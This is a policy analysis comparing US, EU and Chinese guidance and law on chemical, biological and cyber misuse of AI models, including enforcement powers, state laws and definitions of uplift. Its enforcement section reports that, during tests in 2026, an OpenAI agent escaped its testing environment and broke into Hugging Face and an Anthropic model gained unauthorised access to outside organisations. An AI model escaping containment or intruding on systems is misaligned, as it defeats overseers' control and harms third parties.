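# Chemical, biological and cyber misuse provisions in US, EU and Chinese AI guidance

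## The three sets of guidance and how to compare them

Public bodies in the United States, the European Union and China have published guidance on how AI developers should keep their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction or break into computer systems. The US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards laboratory in the Commerce Department. In the EU, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice at the European Commission's invitation. In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

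The three sets of guidance use many of the same terms, but it is much less clear that following them involves the same work. The most detailed American text is an unfinished draft, the European one is a code that companies can choose to sign, and the Chinese one is broad advice to a whole industry, which TC260 rewrites every year.

### Models, weights and misuse

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on a very large and varied body of text, code and often images. It can do many kinds of work, such as translating, writing software, summarising contracts and answering questions about chemistry. American officials usually call this a "foundation model". Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further.

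A developer can keep that file on its own servers and let people reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticizes both arrangements. Users of an open model can remove or weaken its safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. With a closed model, the vendor sets the rules alone, and outsiders struggle to audit them.

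NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft known as AI 800-1, roughly defines misuse as deliberately using a model to cause harm, and misuse risk as the probability and severity of that harm. This excludes accidents. The European definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk covers "attacks or accidents", as reproduced in a sample safety policy for developers by METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models. China's TC260 uses three terms for what can go wrong when people apply AI, meaning roughly mistaken use, abuse and malicious use, and only the last clearly matches NIST's misuse.

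The American guidance also relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and sources already make possible. If a library book would have helped an attacker just as much, the model's marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answer looks alarming.

An invented example shows why the idea is hard to apply. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a person working without a model has a one-in-five chance of managing each. Their chance of completing the attack is about 3 in 10,000. A model that doubles their chance at one step raises this to about 6 in 10,000, while a model that doubles their chance at all five raises it to about 100 in 10,000. The example is simplified, because real steps are not independent. An assessor who finds that a model is excellent at one step therefore knows rather little about how much it helps with the whole attack until they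 have looked at the other four. NIST similarly notes that harm to the public often depends on a chain of tasks, that a model may help with only some of them, and that controls on physical materials may affect the outcome more than the model does.

### Why weapons and cyberattacks

Few people know how to carry out a biological attack or the most damaging cyberattacks, which helps protect the public. A model trained on a large share of published science and code might make some of that knowledge easier to get. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 reflects this worry in its definition of the models that concerned the government. The definition covers models that could help non-experts "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and models that could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws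 automatically.

Two years later, TC260 gave a similar reason in version 2.0 of its framework. It said training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which extremists or terrorists could use to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" them (in the English quoted by China Daily). These verbs are nearly the same as those in Biden's order. TC260 added that such help would undermine existing arms control regimes, a concern any government with a stake in arms control would share.

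An AI model that supplies expertise removes more of the barrier to a cyberattack than to a chemical or biological weapon. Besides skill, a cyberattack needs almost nothing except time and an internet connection, while a weapon also requires materials, equipment and somewhere to work, which a state can police. In version 3.0, TC260 describes attackers who give orders in ordinary language and have the AI carry out complex operations.

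Concern about misuse has persisted. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the British research centre published in August 2026, calls CBRN and cyber misuse by non-state actors "an urgent concern" for governments and companies. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further and reports that the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as credible. These statements are evidence of how seriously officials take the danger, but they don't measure it.

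None of the three governments has a single position, either. China's official white paper on arms control discussed the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses, but according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it omitted cyber misuse and other CBRN risks from AI. The same newsletter reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. TC260's framework is therefore best read as one influential committee's guidance to industry, not as the settled view of the Chinese state.

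### The American documents

One of the two relevant NIST texts is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), finished in July 2024. It is a voluntary companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for organisations that build, buy or use AI. The Profile covers twelve risks, including misuse for weapons. According to AgencyIQ's *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST's new AI guidance*, CBRN already came first on the list in the draft, and most of the pages were tables of suggested actions. The Profile's limitation is its breadth, since a hospital buying a chatbot and a laboratory training a frontier model get the same document.

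AI 800-1 is narrower and much more useful for this subject. The US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had sent comments. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, put more emphasis on marginal risk, and changed the advice so that developers of open models could use it. The guidance is mainly for the "initial developer", the company that trains the model, because that company knows most about the model and controls how it first reaches the public. It also gives shorter advice to eight other groups, from cloud providers to ordinary users.

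NIST had written the draft partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft's release. The comment period still ran until 15 March. As far as the public record shows, NIST has announced neither a final version nor a withdrawal. In March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page listing its guidance, still described AI 800-1 as a second public draft and invited comments by the expired deadline. Meanwhile, NIST published AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4, which draws on workshops with practitioners, in the same series.

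AI 800-1 is probably best described as dormant. It may have been quietly withdrawn, though it would be odd to leave no notice, and a revival does not look likely soon. The unit that wrote it has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes an office with a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent public research, and says the administration had asked its officials to report informally to the White House. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The successor resigned a few months later.

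The draft is still worth comparing with the others because it describes in detail what American government specialists considered good practice on misuse. But it reflects their thinking in January 2025, and models have advanced considerably since then.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting under the Commission's AI Office, and more than a thousand companies, researchers and other participants could comment. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets the duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the Code for that purpose on 1 August 2025.

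The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security deals with weapons and cyberattacks. That chapter applies only to the few providers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A later revision of METR's sample policy (METR, 2025) groups the chapter's ten commitments. The first is to adopt a written safety and security framework, the second to fourth concern assessing risk, and the fifth and sixth concern reducing it. The remaining four cover reports to the AI Office, responsibility inside the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

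The Code's first commitment requires a signatory's framework to be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This differs from AI 800-1, in which NIST set out to collect best practice. The Code's standard rises as the field improves, but that also makes it harder for an auditor to say exactly what the standard is at any given time.

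### The Chinese framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) works under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 published its first framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024, with the stated aim of carrying out President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), written for clients of an American law firm, describes it as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users, a far wider audience than the European chapter has.

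Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure but, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains, refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them by seriousness. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets these annual editions as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence through TC260, having become cautious about new binding law after its rules on generative AI. This is one commentator's interpretation, but the timing of the editions is consistent with it.

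TC260 released Framework 3.0, the third edition, on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms the date and occasion. State research centres, other institutes and companies took part in the drafting. The official file is bilingual, so a foreign auditor can work from TC260's own English. Most English-language commentary still relies on version 2.0, which is now out of date but remains the right text for judging what guidance a Chinese developer had between September 2025 and September 2026.

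TC260 writes that AI has moved from answering questions to performing tasks, and it gives agents (AI systems that plan and act through software tools) their own risk category and a long appendix. The preface lists automated, large-scale cyberattacks among the chief new dangers. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, was asked how a non-mandatory text could lead companies to act. He answered that regulators can measure companies against it when supervising them.

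### Six questions

All three sets of guidance cover weapons, cyberattacks and testing, so a table that only records whether each topic appears will make the three regimes seem to agree. An auditor can get a better picture by asking six narrower questions of every document, in the same order.

1. Do the authors name the risk, specifically enough that a developer knows which uses of its model are at issue?
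2. Do they say how to measure it? "Test for dangerous capabilities" is a weak answer. A strong one tells the developer what kind of test, against what comparison.
3. Do they say how much is too much? The technical name for an answer is acceptance criteria, the stated conditions under which a remaining risk is low enough to proceed.
4. Do they say what to do? They may prescribe a particular safeguard, or they may set a result and leave the means to the developer.
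5. Do they say who checks: the developer itself, an outside evaluator or a public authority?
6. Do they attach a consequence for a developer that falls short?

The questions are in this order because naming a risk is easy, and documents that agree on the first question can disagree completely on the rest. NIST's AI 800-1 covers the first two questions in detail but largely leaves the developer to answer the third and fourth. It sets seven objectives, which range from identifying misuse risk through measuring and mitigating it to disclosing what the developer has done. However, it lets organisations meet them "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks", and describes its detailed practices as examples.

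The yardstick measures only what a text calls for, while a careful company may do far more and a careless one far less. The sixth question is also a little unfair to texts that were not meant to be binding, since any consequence may come from a law behind the guidance, as Wen's remark about the ruler suggests. So the documents have to be read together with those laws.

### One developer, three markets

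The comparison uses the example of a hypothetical company with a single general-purpose model, trained using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company offers the model through an app and an API in the United States, the EU and China, and is considering publishing the weights later.

The computing power used in training puts the model above the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and so within the scope of the Code's safety and security chapter. NIST says computing power is a useful rule of thumb in some cases, but that its relationship to a model's capabilities and misuse risks is uncertain. The company deals directly with people who use its app. It also sees requests made through the API, but these may come from another firm's customers. If it publishes the weights, it cannot see who uses the downloaded copies or what they ask, and it cannot take those copies back.

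The case is somewhat artificial, since the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. The closest real example is probably a Chinese developer with customers abroad. The case is still a useful test because the same model is subject to three sets of expectations, so any difference in what the company has to do must come from the rules and not the technology.

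## Finding out which rules bind the developer

A company releasing one model in the US, EU and China needs to work out which rules bind it before it tests anything. The Code of Practice, AI 800-1 and Framework 3.0 are all voluntary, but developers also face binding rules in the EU and China, and increasingly in the United States. The company therefore needs to establish which authority can act against a developer that ignores the guidance, and on what legal basis.

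### The law behind the EU's voluntary code

The company's model already exceeds the AI Act's computing threshold, so it counts as a model with systemic risk unless the company can show otherwise. This rule is in Article 51, as reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, an edition of the rules by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Large training runs are planned well in advance, so the company will usually know early, and the deadline can pass before the model exists.

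In the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject this argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

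Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a non-profit's online copy of the Act's text, sets out four duties for the provider of a model in scope. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Article 55 names neither CBRN weapons nor attacks on other people's computers. Those appear in recital 110, part of the preamble, which lists lower barriers to CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that need attention. A recital helps a court interpret the law but creates no duty of its own, so much of the guidance on which systemic risks a provider should look for comes from the Code.

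Providers can show compliance by following an approved code, by meeting a harmonised European standard once one exists, or by other adequate means that the Commission assesses. A standard carries more legal weight because, under Article 55, meeting one creates a presumption of conformity, while following a code does not. A signatory can rely on the Code as evidence, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient.

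According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the European Commission has the stronger option of approving a code through an implementing act and giving it "general validity" across the Union. But the Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the current Code as an "adequate voluntary tool".

### What signing the Code changes

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the main deadlines for companies that sign. A company must confirm its safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation, and a report on the model before release. Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but newer models get no such grace period.

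Signing the Code also means that the Commission will focus on whether the company follows it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. It may also face more requests for information and model access, because the Office knows less about what it is doing. The Commission is therefore likely to use the Code as a reference point for non-signatories too, which is the best reason to treat it as more than advice.

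The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act apply whether or not a company signs the Code of Practice. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite companies to sign again if it updates the text. A company can also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it skips.

Most of the large Western developers have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission lists 21 names, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Reuters reported xAI's decision in July 2025 (*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). The partial signature matters little here, because that is the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks. xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

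The list seems to have shrunk. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The Commission does not explain the difference, though it warns that new signatures can take time to appear.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it either. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are known partly for their open-weight models, so the signatories are a poor sample of the developers whose models anyone can download. However, the Commission can test a published model without asking permission.

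### European powers, fines and first cases

The Commission could not enforce any of this during the first year, because its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, officials can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and impose fines. The amendment that the EU adopted in summer 2026, often called the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains, but it did not change the 2 August date.

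A Commission regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets officials ask for source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. They can tell the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings. No American or British testing body has comparable powers.

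*Article 101*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act help site, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A start-up with turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the article also requires fines to be proportionate.

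The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Three of the four grounds for a fine concern cooperation: failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure the Commission asked for, and withholding access to a model. A provider that manages misuse well can therefore still be fined for how it responds to officials. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take the provider's Code commitments into account, presumably in the provider's favour, though the wording is unclear. The provider gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

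The AI Office has started to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the Office, describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The Office now expects providers to have done the groundwork.

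The first serious test followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes such a statement as new in connection with specific incidents.

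In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal probes could open that month.

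It is legally unsettled whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin cites lawyers who think its research exemption excludes testing, and the definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would add little if everything before launch fell outside the Act. The exemption probably protects a company better when the tested model has never been on sale in any form than when it is a version of a product already available in the EU.

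In both cases the models carried out the attacks themselves during tests, so neither case concerns misuse. As of early December 2026, European enforcement on weapons and deliberate cyber misuse has consisted of questions to providers, and the Commission has not yet shown how strictly it would interpret the Code on either.

### American guidance after Executive Order 14110

NIST is not a regulator, and it could not fine a company for ignoring AI 800-1 or the Generative AI Profile even while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force. The order did, however, use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The reports were to cover security measures and the results of adversarial tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and for cyber capabilities.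 In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting regular, but it never finished the rule. When President Trump revoked the order, the government lost its only compulsory source of information about misuse testing, and NIST's guidance lost its political sponsor.

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, the first of its two name changes. At the same time, the Commerce Department gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The two subjects of AI 800-1's appendices therefore remained part of the office's work after the change of administration, but it can still test a company's model before release only if the company agrees.

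The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds a second set of promises. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors would check against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

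The Accord is still voluntary, so it matters to the hypothetical company only if the company signs. Officials could exert pressure in other ways, such as through government contracts. A company that publicly makes a promise and breaks it might also face a claim of deceptive conduct under ordinary consumer law, though that route would be indirect and slow.

### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

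The binding American rules come from the states and work quite differently from the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a framework for preventing misuse and comply with it, but leaves the choice of measures to them. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with CBRN weapons. It must also cover safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

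California's training compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under Article 55 but outside the main duties of SB 53, unless it had also trained a model above California's threshold. The EU's test is based on the model, while California's also takes the company's size into account.

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary document enforceable against it, but only as far as the document's wording allows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when such capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous. Because an ambiguous framework is easier to defend than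 a clear one, the law gives developers an incentive to write vaguely. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can complain, but only the attorney general can bring a case for a civil penalty.

New York and Illinois follow the same model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The state has already opened registration for them (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Under California's version, the public mostly has to trust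 the company's account of its own compliance. The Illinois audits address that gap, although an auditor can only compare the company's conduct with what the company wrote.

NIST guidance plays a small role under SB 53. The law requires developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" but lets them choose which, so a developer could cite either NIST's AI 800-1 or an industry group's paper. Federal documents can replace state rules only for incident reporting. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for those rules, and a developer that opts into it then breaks state law if it fails to comply. AI 800-1 is an unlikely candidate because it is a dormant draft.

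Texas gave NIST a more direct role. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging violence or crime. A company that finds its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the Generative AI Profile or a comparable framework. The law also protects a developer when somebody else puts its system to a forbidden use, which is how misuse usually happens. Texas's law is the only one of these state laws to name NIST's guidance, and it uses that guidance as a defence, mostly for conduct that AI 800-1 does not cover.

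### China's binding layer

The developer's legal duties in China come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023, and from older laws on networks and data. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based, and exempt research and in-house use. Among many other restrictions, they prohibit services from generating content that promotes terrorism, extremism or violence. A provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must warn, restrict or cut off that user, and report the matter. This requirement is closer to a binding rule on misuse than anything at the US federal level, although the Measures do not mention chemical or biological weapons.

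Read literally, the Measures cover services, and publishing a model's weights for download isn't a service. Chinese firms that build public products on the downloaded model would have to comply with the Measures.

For a public app, the main hurdle is filing, and the company would go through it roughly as follows.

1. The company works out whether it must file. The Measures require this of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice takes in almost any public chatbot. An app that merely calls an already filed model usually needs only a lighter registration with the provincial office.
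2. It assesses its own service, or hires an assessor, against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which covers training data, the model and its answers.
3. It sends the results to the cyberspace office of its province, together with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. The provincial office checks the papers and tries out the model. It can return the application for corrections or pass it up to the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing.
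5. The Cyberspace Administration makes the decision. If it accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and a number, which the provider must display.

China's "filing" procedure works like a licence, because a service that fails to get through cannot lawfully launch to the public, although the Chinese term normally means putting something on record. A company that officials turn back can correct its service and try again. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of successful services, 302 by the end of 2024, but no list of failures or reasons for them. An outside auditor can therefore learn that a model passed but not what nearly stopped it. A foreign company would in practice also need a local entity or partner, and the Measures allow the authorities to block services from abroad that break the rules.

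Chinese regulators act against companies that skip the filing procedure. In 2024 a district cyberspace office in Chongqing warned a local firm that had offered ChatGPT to the public without filing, and ordered it to stop. In a national campaign the following year, the Cyberspace Administration reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase, which covered unfiled services as well as tools for cloning faces and voices. These cases show that the Chinese state can remove an AI product quickly. Because they concerned content, impersonation and missing paperwork, they are little evidence of how it would treat a model that gave dangerous chemistry advice.

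China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the top fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. In a new article on AI, the legislature promises support for research, better ethical rules and stronger safety supervision. The article gives the authorities a legal basis for later rules but places no specific duties on developers. The law's older ban on supplying tools made specifically for breaking into networks is more relevant to cyber misuse, but a general-purpose model would probably fall outside it because it isn't built specifically for intrusion.

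China's maximum fine is less than a tenth of the EU's €15 million, but comparing fines alone is misleading because a company whose filing is refused loses access to the whole Chinese market.

### Whether Chinese guidance hardens faster

The dates are less clear evidence than one might expect for the claim, often made by observers of Chinese policy, that Chinese guidance turns into binding standards faster than NIST's.

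| Guidance | First published | What gave it legal effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003, on the security of generative AI services | February 2024 | National standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect November 2025 | 20 months |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | A defence in Texas law, in effect January 2026 | 17 months |
| NIST's AI 800-1 | July 2024 (draft) | None | – |
| TC260's framework, weapons provisions | September 2024 | None in the standard used for filing | – |

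The Texas legislature took slightly less time than the Chinese standards system, but the intervals are a poor measure of speed. GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its name indicates, and companies follow it because the filing offices judge them by it. Those offices could use TC260-003 in the same way from the day it appeared, so it had practical force almost at once, although it was technically advice. In Texas, by contrast, a company can ignore the Profile entirely as long as it commits no violation. The observers are therefore right on the general claim, but more because of the regulator behind the standards body than because of the pace of drafting.

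China can quickly turn AI guidance into obligations, but the Cyberspace Administration has so far done this mainly for what chatbots may say, not for chemical, biological or cyber misuse. TC260-003 mentioned malicious software and biological and chemical weapons in its introduction, as long-term concerns. The 31 risks that developers must test for in order to file mostly concern political and social content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and individual rights, and none is specifically about help with such weapons. The AI Safety Governance Framework has warned about weapons since 2024, but that warning has not become a condition of filing.

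## Defining dangerous help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

A developer has to decide which of its model's answers count as dangerous help. A model that explains how an infection spreads may be helping a nurse, a vaccine maker or, very rarely, someone planning an attack. American, European and Chinese drafters describe the danger in two ways. The first is that people may get information they should not have, so a developer would check what its model knows and tells people. The second is that people may become able to do something they could not do before, so a developer has to find out what people manage to do with the model.

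### Four definitions

| Text | Weapons covered | What counts as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (US, 2024) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, plus other dangerous materials | "Eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities" |
| AI 800-1, Appendix D (US, 2025 draft) | Chemical and biological | Help in overcoming technical, operational or motivational barriers, beyond what people could already manage |
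| Code of Practice, Appendix 1.4 (EU, 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry", or significantly raising the impact of an attack |
| Framework 2.0 (China, 2025) | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" |

An earlier draft of NIST's Profile covered "lowered barriers to entry or eased access", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024). The final text, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), removed lowered barriers from the weapons entry and added design capabilities, but kept lowered barriers in the hacking entry. In the weapons entry, "synthesis" means pulling scattered information together, not making a chemical.

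Six months later, in AI 800-1, NIST went back to barriers and sorted them into three kinds.

- Technical barriers are the scientific difficulties of making and delivering a chemical or biological agent. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing and cannot easily write down. A model might lower these barriers with detailed guidance.
- Operational barriers are practical: premises, equipment, money, time, staff, and suppliers that screen their customers. A model cannot supply a laboratory, but it may help someone work out how little they need.
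- Motivational barriers include never having thought of using such a weapon, believing it too difficult, and fearing exposure. A model can make a daunting project look manageable. It can also reduce the need for collaborators, any of whom might go to the police.

NIST also wants developers to consider marginal risk separately for each kind of attacker, since some could already succeed without a model. It notes that an attacker who gets past the technical barriers but not the operational ones may still do limited harm. The draft's introduction mentions radiological and nuclear weapons, but NIST wrote no appendix on them, so the draft offers only its general method for nuclear misuse.

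The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also refers to barriers to entry but adds impact. A trained microbiologist faces few barriers, so a definition based on barriers alone would miss a model that only helped her do more damage. The definition covers every stage from design to use. Its weak point is the word "significantly", which applies to both barriers and impact but has no numerical threshold. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list, so a signatory cannot assume that other kinds of help are out of scope.

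In the weapons passage of TC260's Framework 2.0, quoted in English in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), "loss of control" means losing control of knowledge about weapons and the ability to make them. The European code uses the term for a separate risk, that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), TC260 has in mind both training data and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers.

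Chinese specialists consider technical capability as well as information. 鲁, 肖 and colleagues (2026) write in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report on AI misuse by non-state groups, that frontier AI is profoundly changing how people acquire both technical capability and expertise. This view is close to NIST's idea of barriers.

### Controlling information or measuring ability

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than without it. The distinction between information and uplift matters because a forbidden fact may help nobody, and a model can help a great deal without revealing any forbidden facts.

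The case for focusing on information is partly practical. A developer can search its training data and test its model's refusals without recruiting volunteers or guessing who the attackers are. The scattering of public information also protects people, because an attacker has to find the pieces and know which to trust. The case is stronger for nuclear weapons, since governments keep much of the design information secret. A model that revealed it would do damage even if nobody could build the device soon.

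An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, separates whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will refuse to share that knowledge with someone who has terrorist intent. The article assumes that every frontier model will eventually have enough knowledge to help terrorists. If so, models will differ mainly in what they share, and the article found no apparent plans to measure this systematically.

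However, NIST concedes in the Profile that the relevant biological and chemical information is often already public. Controls on information can also miss the most important help, because a model could refuse every question that mentions a weapon and still give a novice all the ordinary laboratory advice they need.

Others would rather measure ability, because they think attackers lack it. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has limited extremists' mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, since planning and carrying out an attack takes special knowledge. On this view, a developer should measure how much expertise its model adds, not count the forbidden facts it contains. Measuring this uplift also spares students and researchers from refusals that protect nobody.

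But uplift is hard to measure. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they use safer substitute tasks and have to argue that the results carry over. They usually report an average, but an attack may need only one unusually able person, so NIST suggests looking closely at the best performers. The baseline also rises over time. If testers compare a new model with everything people already have, including last year's models, each new model may add only a little and pass, even though the total gain since the first chatbots is large. Testers can guard against this by adding a group that uses no AI.

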